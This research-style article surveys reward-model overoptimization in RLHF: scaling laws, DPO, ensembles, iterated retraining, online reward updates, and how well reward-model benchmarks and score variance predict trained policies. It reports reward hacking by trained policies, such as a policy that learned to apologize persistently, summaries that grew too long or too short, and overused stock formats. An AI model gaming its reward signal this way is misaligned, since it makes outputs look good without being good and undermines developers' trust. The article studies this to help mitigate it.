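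When the 25 models were used to select the best of 16 outputs, pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements could be near-ties, but reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top-ranked outputs significantly lower than the model itself did, and this gap didn't disappear in larger models. Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse, especially with a weak KL penalty. Changing the random seed hardly affected offline accuracy, but it changed which outputs a reward model overrated.

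### What changes the curve?

Larger proxies did better in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters, except that in reinforcement learning a single value of α fit every size, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the height of the peak for different proxy sizes.

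More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

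A larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's flaws any sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and reference scores was almost the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes, and they warn that the formulas may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

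At any given divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without it, but no higher reference scores. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The curves of true quality for reinforcement learning and best-of-n look very different when plotted against KL divergence, but fairly similar when plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to achieve the same early improvement in true quality, and then reached a higher peak.

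### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the tilt formula, which gives the best policy for any reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and c(x) depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, c(x) cancels out. The policy's own probabilities can therefore play the part of a reward model, and training adjusts them with the same loss that a reward model would use. Nothing in this process searches for outputs that a scorer overrates, so one might hope to avoid overoptimization.

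Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in true quality anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

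The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The general shape of the curve therefore also holds for this kind of training, but we can't tell from these data which of the two formulas is better.

In these experiments, offline accuracy, the share of comparisons that a policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, was nearly useless for predicting the policy's win rate. With DPO and SLiC, the two had little or no relation. With IPO they were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better.

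Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at first. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or each has almost none and C has nearly 100%. In a small simulated environment with a single comparison between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. Real datasets also leave nearly all possible answers unjudged, so quality can fall even without a separate scorer to exploit.

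### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, finding that the peak true gain grows roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This follows the bound from the previous section, σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of answers that suit the prompt.

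The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. The first concerns K. The starting policy chooses without knowing anything about quality, so the quality of its choice is normally distributed around the average. A standard inequality limits how much any average can change when the KL divergence is at most K. Here it gives, for every positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2K).

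The second part depends on the data, where M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because answers are independent in the model, any answer outside the data has only average expected quality. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best answer among those that appear in the data and suit the prompt. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the largest of m independent normal draws is on average no more than σ · √(2 · log m) above the mean. More comparisons give more chances to find a good answer, but each new answer is less likely to beat the best so far.

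The paper also describes a scheme that comes within a factor of √2 of this limit when M and K are large. It ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair once. The gap is wider in terms of divergence. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the scheme stops benefiting from extra divergence at about 6.7 nats, while the upper bound allows gains up to 13.3. In best-of-n sampling, these values correspond to about 2,000 and 1.6 million samples. The bound also levels off where real curves fall, because it describes the best possible use of the data, whereas an actual reward model can overrate answers its training data doesn't cover.

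To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average reference score. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern persisted when they randomly changed a third of the labels.

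Log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The choice hardly matters to a developer, because doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add about 9% of the improvement from the whole 500-fold increase if quality follows the √(log M) curve, and about 11% if it follows the log M curve.

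The experiment has other limitations. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. The researchers also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers according to the tilt formula, without training a policy. Unlike a trained policy, this method can't produce answers outside that sample. The reference scores again came from a model, not a person, and the researchers used them to locate each peak. A developer wouldn't have those scores.

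### Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs

A developer can also try to move the peak. An obvious way is to stop before quality falls, collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and the total is

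d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k to the true gain. The peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high, because each round can run to its own peak, so four rounds would quadruple the achievable gain. This growth can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Retraining also doesn't reduce the ordinary noise that they associate with α.

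*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the procedure in simulation, again with a reference model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the proxies came closer to the reference, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated it. The most robust variant restarted each round from the original policy. Restarting discards the distance already covered, which loses some of the flexibility that made retraining attractive in the formula. Retraining therefore helps, but much less than the formula implies for large k.

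### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several proxies and distrust any output on which they disagree. Suppose four of them give an output a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, so the one mistaken proxy still raises the score. Taking the lowest score instead gives 2, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried all three rules with ensembles of five proxies that were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed. They used both clean labels and labels with 25% flipped to imitate disagreement among human labelers. In best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, they saw no overoptimization with the lowest-score rule or the variance rule. With flipped labels, the final reference score was up to about 75% higher than with a single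 proxy. The plain mean still led to overoptimization when labels were flipped.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality. The KL penalty was thus more useful with an ensemble than with a single proxy, where it merely acted as early stopping.

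Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, and the best ones combined models from different pretraining runs. Models that share a pretraining run tend to overrate the same outputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an output is good. But even in the more diverse ensembles, all the members shared some flaws. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, policies trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats.

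The difference in labels probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Randomly flipped labels make proxies disagree, which the cautious rules can detect. Human comparisons also contain consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which every proxy learns. If all five members give a bad output a 7, the scores have zero variance and no rule for combining them will reveal the mistake.

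Diversity also takes a lot of compute, because it requires several pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared model or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the follow-up work on parameter averaging and other efficient ensembles covered only models with the same pretraining, which are the most likely to share errors.

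### Updating the reward model during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy therefore learned to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed. With a fixed reward model, nothing in the training loop would have corrected the mistake.

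Their method, R2M, updates the reward model at every training step without collecting new human labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a text. These change as the policy changes, and in the researchers' tests they differed noticeably between normal responses and ones that exploited the reward model. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, eight in the dialogue experiments. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one and trains the reward model on that pair. To save computing power, it updates only the scoring layer and the component that processes the hidden states.

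On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 38.2% of comparisons after training with R2M and 30.2% after the same training with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states seem essential, since the win rate fell to 26.4% when the researchers replaced them with random noise, and was 31.8% when they updated only the scoring layer, without hidden states.

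Policies trained with R2M also moved further from their starting point and still won more often, which suggests that the decline came later or was milder. But Huang and colleagues report win rates only for finished policies, so we can't plot true quality against KL divergence to find the peak. R2M's way of labeling pairs is also a concern, because if an apology raises a response's score enough to make it the highest of the eight, R2M counts that response as the winner and trains the reward model to favor it even more.

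## Do reward model benchmarks predict the model that gets trained?

Developers can choose from dozens of public reward models, but measuring how each performs under optimization takes a lot of computation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, needed more than 500,000 model calls per reward model to do it for mathematics problems. Scoring a reward model on a benchmark takes far less computation. Several groups have optimized against many reward models in the same way to check whether those with higher benchmark scores give better results.

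### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the reference and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured each proxy's pairwise accuracy against the reference on RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark.

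Wen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a proxy delivered. If optimizing against the reference itself raises the reference score by 2 points, and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the share is 75%. They optimized either with best-of-1,280, which is about 6.2 nats from the starting policy, or with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

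The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, whose values imply that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better outcome about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO, compared with 50% for guessing.

The most accurate proxy was usually a good choice, though often not the best one. Wen and colleagues calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the policy it produced, which would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for picking one of nine proxies at random.

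Proxies with similar accuracy could produce very different outcomes. Some outcomes were far from what accuracy would predict if the proxies' errors were independent normal noise. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, true quality hardly fell with one reference but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even though the accuracies were similar.

Flipping labels also produces reward models of very unequal quality, which makes them easy to rank. Wen and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with reward models that differed only in the amount of training data. Their accuracies were close, and the correlation was much lower. A developer choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard is also comparing models with similar accuracies.

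### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning disagree

RewardBench 2 scores appear to predict best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues used the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. For each prompt, they picked the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average quality of the answers picked with each reward model had a correlation of 0.87 with that model's RewardBench 2 score.

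But the benchmark and the task were very similar. Most of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers, and the task was to pick the best of 16, which moves only 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers also deliberately chose a weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many questions right that the reward models had few wrong answers to rule out, and results on the different tests stopped correlating with each other. The 0.87 figure may therefore not carry over to a strong model.

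Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for PPO training. Each run started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table below, the two result columns are averages over different sets of tests, so they can't be compared.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, training data matched to the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
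| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, training data from another source | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 benchmark points had practically no effect on the trained policy. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. All nine brought the policy close to 60.3, the score the Tulu developers had reached by training directly on the same preference data with DPO. This suggests that something other than the reward model was limiting the result.

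The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely helped in PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score ranked first of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling but 15th in PPO, where it raised the policy's average score from 54.1 to 54.5.

These runs also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models the researchers include. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but without the three reward models that had flipped labels, it is −0.72. Including a few terrible reward models can therefore make a benchmark look reliable even though it may be misleading for comparing plausible candidates.

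The PPO results also somewhat overstate how well training went, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs across several training settings. If a policy improved and then got worse, the table shows only its best score.

### Why would the base model matter?

Different developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B from the same pretrained Llama model. If a mismatch between models this similar can spoil PPO training, it could be a common problem.

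The evidence comes from only 17 runs, though, all of which trained the same policy, and only three used a reward model built from Llama. For the two reward models trained on data from another source, the answers and labels differed as well as the prompts, so the prompts may not explain their weaker results. Malik and colleagues did repeat the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

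This finding seems to conflict with one by Wen and colleagues, who asked whether a benchmark should consist of answers written by the policy the developer plans to optimize. They found no consistent benefit. For best-of-n, accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for answers from three other models and 0.75 for RewardBench's original mixture. For PPO, the correlation was higher for the policy's own answers than for the original mixture (0.65 compared with 0.61), but the difference is within the margin of error.

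The two findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues varied who wrote the test answers, while Malik and colleagues varied which model they built the reward model from. In Wen and colleagues' main experiments, all ten reward models and the policy started from the same Llama model, so there was no mismatch to detect.

Testing on the policy's own answers probably wouldn't have exposed the mismatch in the Malik experiments either. Their best-of-16 test used answers from the same Tulu model that PPO then trained, and the Llama-based reward models chose among those answers better than the other reward models did. The problem arose later, as PPO changed the policy.

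One possible cause is a bias Malik and colleagues found in reward models, which tend to give slightly higher scores to answers from their own model family. This bias hardly matters when all 16 candidates come from Tulu, but PPO could raise the score by making the policy write more like Llama, whether or not its answers improved. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Human votes on the trained models

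All the outcomes so far came from automatic tests or other reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead. The researchers picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model labeled the answer it scored highest as the winner and an answer at a random rank as the loser. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

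Only five of the nine trained policies scored above the original model, which had 1178 points on the site's scale. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, too close to the original to tell apart. The best policy had 1216 points, so people would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. Bigger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy with 1204 points, compared with 1173 for the 20-billion-parameter version.

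RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with these results. But all nine reward models came from the top of that leaderboard, where differences are small, so the correlation doesn't show that a high RewardBench score is harmful in general. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark, because scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those the team had trained itself.

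Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, partly from 16,038 human votes on answers by 20 language models. Simple accuracy on those votes best predicted how well the trained policies performed, and the paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures and categories of prompts, so luck probably contributed to the best measure's result.

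Another plausible measure is how well the ranking of the 20 language models by a reward model's scores matches their ranking by human votes. This agreement had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. On difficult prompts, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked the language models best of the nine but was the least accurate on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was no better than the original model. The reward model that ranked the language models worst led to one of the better policies, with 1200 points. Errors on single answers can cancel out in an average over thousands of votes, but training uses the individual judgments. In a summary called *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a training signal and rank agreement to choose a judge for comparing models.

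Accuracy predicted the outcome slightly better, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. The same was true of nearly every measure. They think this is because a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training, even when its average score is high.

This experiment used fairly light optimization. The reward models chose among answers from the original Llama model and never scored answers the policy wrote as it changed during training. Frick and colleagues warn that an algorithm such as PPO might need a reward model with different qualities.

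The benchmark includes a small test under optimization, in which a reward model picks from up to 32 answers with checkable solutions. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. When InternLM2's smaller reward model picked from answers by Claude 3 Haiku, the share of its picks that were correct peaked at 56.5% and fell to 46.2% with 32 answers. With answers by Llama-3-8B, the share fell only from 60.8% to 58.1%. Yet the policy trained against this reward model was the third best of nine, and this kind of measure predicted the votes less well than accuracy did.

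### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with highly accurate ones. They used reward models based on Longformer, an older language model designed for long texts, and trained policies to give relevant, factual and complete answers to questions. They evaluated the results with separate, highly accurate reward models.

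The finding by Chen and colleagues implies that better accuracy can make the outcome worse, which is a stronger claim than a weak correlation. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues support a milder version. If every decent reward model leads to about the same policy, the top result will often come from the middle of the ranking by chance. The evaluators in the Chen experiment were also models, so shared flaws are possible here too.

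Still, reward models can differ in ways that affect training but not accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that one such difference is how widely their scores vary across the policy's answers.

### Which test questions predict best?

If accuracy is a weak predictor, the choice of answers in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Wen and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt by reference score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO when it compared top answers with middling ones. They suggest this is because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to judge more of the very good answers correctly. If so, accuracy on a benchmark full of obviously bad answers would be a poor guide to PPO results.

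How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the wording and subject of the test prompts. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the prompts, accuracy became steadily worse at predicting PPO results, while simple paraphrasing did less damage to predictions for best-of-n. Best-of-n results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics questions, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other categories. For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results within mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects performance on others.

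Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons constant, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-n and was insignificant for PPO.

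Kim and colleagues found much larger effects in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. They used each of 14 public reward models for best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers. For each model, they fitted one curve to the proxy score and another to the share of correct answers, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the curve for correct answers. The result is near zero if the proxy score rises only as much as the share of correct answers, and it grows as the two diverge.

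They then built 16 different benchmarks from the same 500 mathematics problems and checked how well each predicted this measure of overoptimization. The table covers five of these benchmarks and two policies. It gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that the benchmark score accounts for.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
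| One by a human | One by an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

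The first design, which RewardBench used for mathematics, was useless here. The human solutions skipped steps and averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4's wrong answers were much longer, so a reward model could score well just by preferring short answers. Having GPT-4o write out the human solutions step by step removed most of this shortcut. Using wrong answers from many models helped further because they contained different mistakes, whereas three versions of one answer mostly repeated the same mistake.

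A benchmark can also be tuned too closely to one kind of optimization. The designs that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization but 0.74 for PPO, while others that predicted overoptimization less well exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Part of the reason is the scoring rule. Requiring every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one suits best-of-n, which uses only the top-scoring answer. PPO learns from all the scores, and its results were better predicted by giving partial credit for each correctly ranked pair. Kim and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmark design. The study tested 16 designs on 14 reward models, so some differences between designs could be due to chance.

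Outside mathematics, Kim and colleagues tested only best-of-16, with nine reward models. Their benchmark design predicted coding results better than existing benchmarks did. For safety, they measured how well the chosen answers handled harmful and harmless requests. Scores on another benchmark, RM-Bench, had a strong negative correlation with this measure, while scores on their design had a positive rank correlation of over 0.6. However, an AI judge assessed the answers, and the r² for their design was not significant.

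### When is a benchmark enough?

A benchmark is enough to choose a reward model for best-of-n with a few dozen samples if the benchmark's prompts resemble the ones the developer cares about and its wrong answers come from many models. A benchmark can also rule out very bad reward models. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models trained on flipped labels scored lowest on the benchmark, and training against two of them left the policy no better, or much worse, than before.

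For reinforcement learning, a developer should first exclude reward models from a different model family than the policy, however well they score. The benchmark may not identify the best of the decent ones that remain, so the developer would have to train with several and compare the resulting policies. This advice rests on small experiments by Wen, Frick, Malik and Kim and their colleagues, who all optimized policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of their results show that a high benchmark score makes long training runs safe.

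Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. They trained two reward models on the same data with the same settings, one starting from Llama and the other from Tulu. The Llama version scored 72.6 on the benchmark and improved the Tulu policy by 0.4 points. The Tulu version scored 68.0 and improved the same policy by 6.3 points.

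## Why can a less accurate reward model train a better model?

In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the reward models that were best at choosing among 16 answers barely improved the policy in PPO training. This may be because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

### When all answers get similar scores

PPO is a policy gradient method, which means that it makes sampled answers more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. The simplest mathematical version gives each possible answer y a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, the logit changes at the rate

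π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score on that prompt. If all the likely answers have similar scores, each score is close to V and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores the answers 0.02, 0.01 and 0, because most of its range goes to answers that this policy almost never writes. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.01, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. At the start of training, the average true quality of the policy's answers rises about 50 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

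Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a limit of this kind for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The gradient for a prompt determines how strongly that prompt changes the policy, and its size is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the answers' scores raised to the power 2/3. Dividing the standard deviation by 1,000 therefore divides the limit by 100, however bad the answers are. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so prompts whose answers have nearly equal scores still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

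A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proves that the time needed for any fixed improvement grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. For any starting policy, even some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow. A reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can still train the policy quickly if it scores one good answer far above the rest. If there are 1,000 possible answers and it ranks only the pairs containing that answer correctly, its accuracy is 0.2%. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

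Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance, but in practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and multiplication also amplifies the sampling noise. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, multiplying the scores didn't change the pattern of results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead tries a training loss designed to spread out the scores of its learned cost model.

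### Does the variance of the scores predict the outcome?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six reward models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the reference scores. Five were ordinary reward models that correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The sixth used the reference scores but divided them by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but lowered the variance.

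The policy improved significantly more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. That mostly confirms the mathematics, since dividing the scores by 1,000 almost stops learning on those prompts. More surprisingly, early in training, training on an ordinary reward model also raised the reference score faster than training on the unaltered reference scores.

Across the six reward models, the early gain in reference score correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. Including the artificial reward model partly explains the negative correlation. In repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better, with a correlation of 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.29 to 0.89 in the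 repeats.

Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give one policy's typical answers widely different scores and another's similar scores. The researchers tried four public reward models on two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One was a version they had fine-tuned on example answers, and the other was the standard instruction-following release. The table shows the gain in reference score.

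| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain, researchers' version | Gain, standard release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The Tulu reward model was the best choice for one version and the worst for the other. Its lead disappeared when the researchers switched to GRPO, another policy gradient method, so the ranking also depends on the algorithm, or partly on chance. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with both versions and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers, and the reference score rose far less.

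### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reward model's mistakes affect training. A high score for a bad answer is harmful because the policy may learn to produce that answer. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer is common, since the policy may keep producing it for a long time before finding anything better.

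An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because training then lowers the answer's probability. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless, but only for a while, because the proof requires such answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. Under strong optimization, a flaw in one of a policy's 1,000 outputs can still come to dominate its outputs, as in the earlier example of invented sources.

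An error can even help if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy often produces. Shang and colleagues simulate a toy case in which a prompt has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. In one version, the policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average reward is 0.

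With the true rewards, the logit of the best answer grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast because the policy gives that answer ten times as often. Probabilities must add up to one, so the best answer becomes less likely at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, nearly all its outputs score 0.8, so the variance of the reward falls close to zero and training stalls.

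If a reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average score is −0.9. Only the best answer scores above that, so its probability rises from the start. In the simulation, the policy moved directly to the best answer. The two training times differed more when the best answer was initially rarer.

The wrong score helps only later in training. At the start, it slightly lowers true quality, because the policy moves away from mediocre answers faster than it moves toward the best one. A developer who stopped training early would therefore do better with the true rewards. The initial variance of the scores would also be misleading, since it is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the wrong score.

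### How far does the theorem reach?

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay from rewarding the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The theorem covers a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of its fixed features and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights. The theorem assumes that the answers share no features and that training follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise.

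The theorem also applies only to certain starting policies. With the toy rewards, the policy must initially give the mediocre answer a probability above 90% and the best answer a probability below about one in a million. The simulations started far outside these limits and still stalled, including when the researchers estimated gradients from samples. The effect therefore seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

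The proven slowdown is modest in relative terms. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, training time is at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true rewards and at most on the order of 1/p when the mediocre answer's reward is lowered. The ratio of these bounds grows as p^(−1/13), so making the best answer a million times rarer raises the ratio only about threefold.

Giving mediocre answers a low score may help or hurt a real language model, depending partly on how similar those answers are to excellent ones. Shang and colleagues show that if the two share features, learning to give the mediocre answer can also make the best one more likely. When they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may even be necessary. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay caused by rewarding the mediocre answer gets worse. A mediocre essay probably shares many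 features with an excellent one, but a shortcut that avoids the real task may share few with a proper solution.

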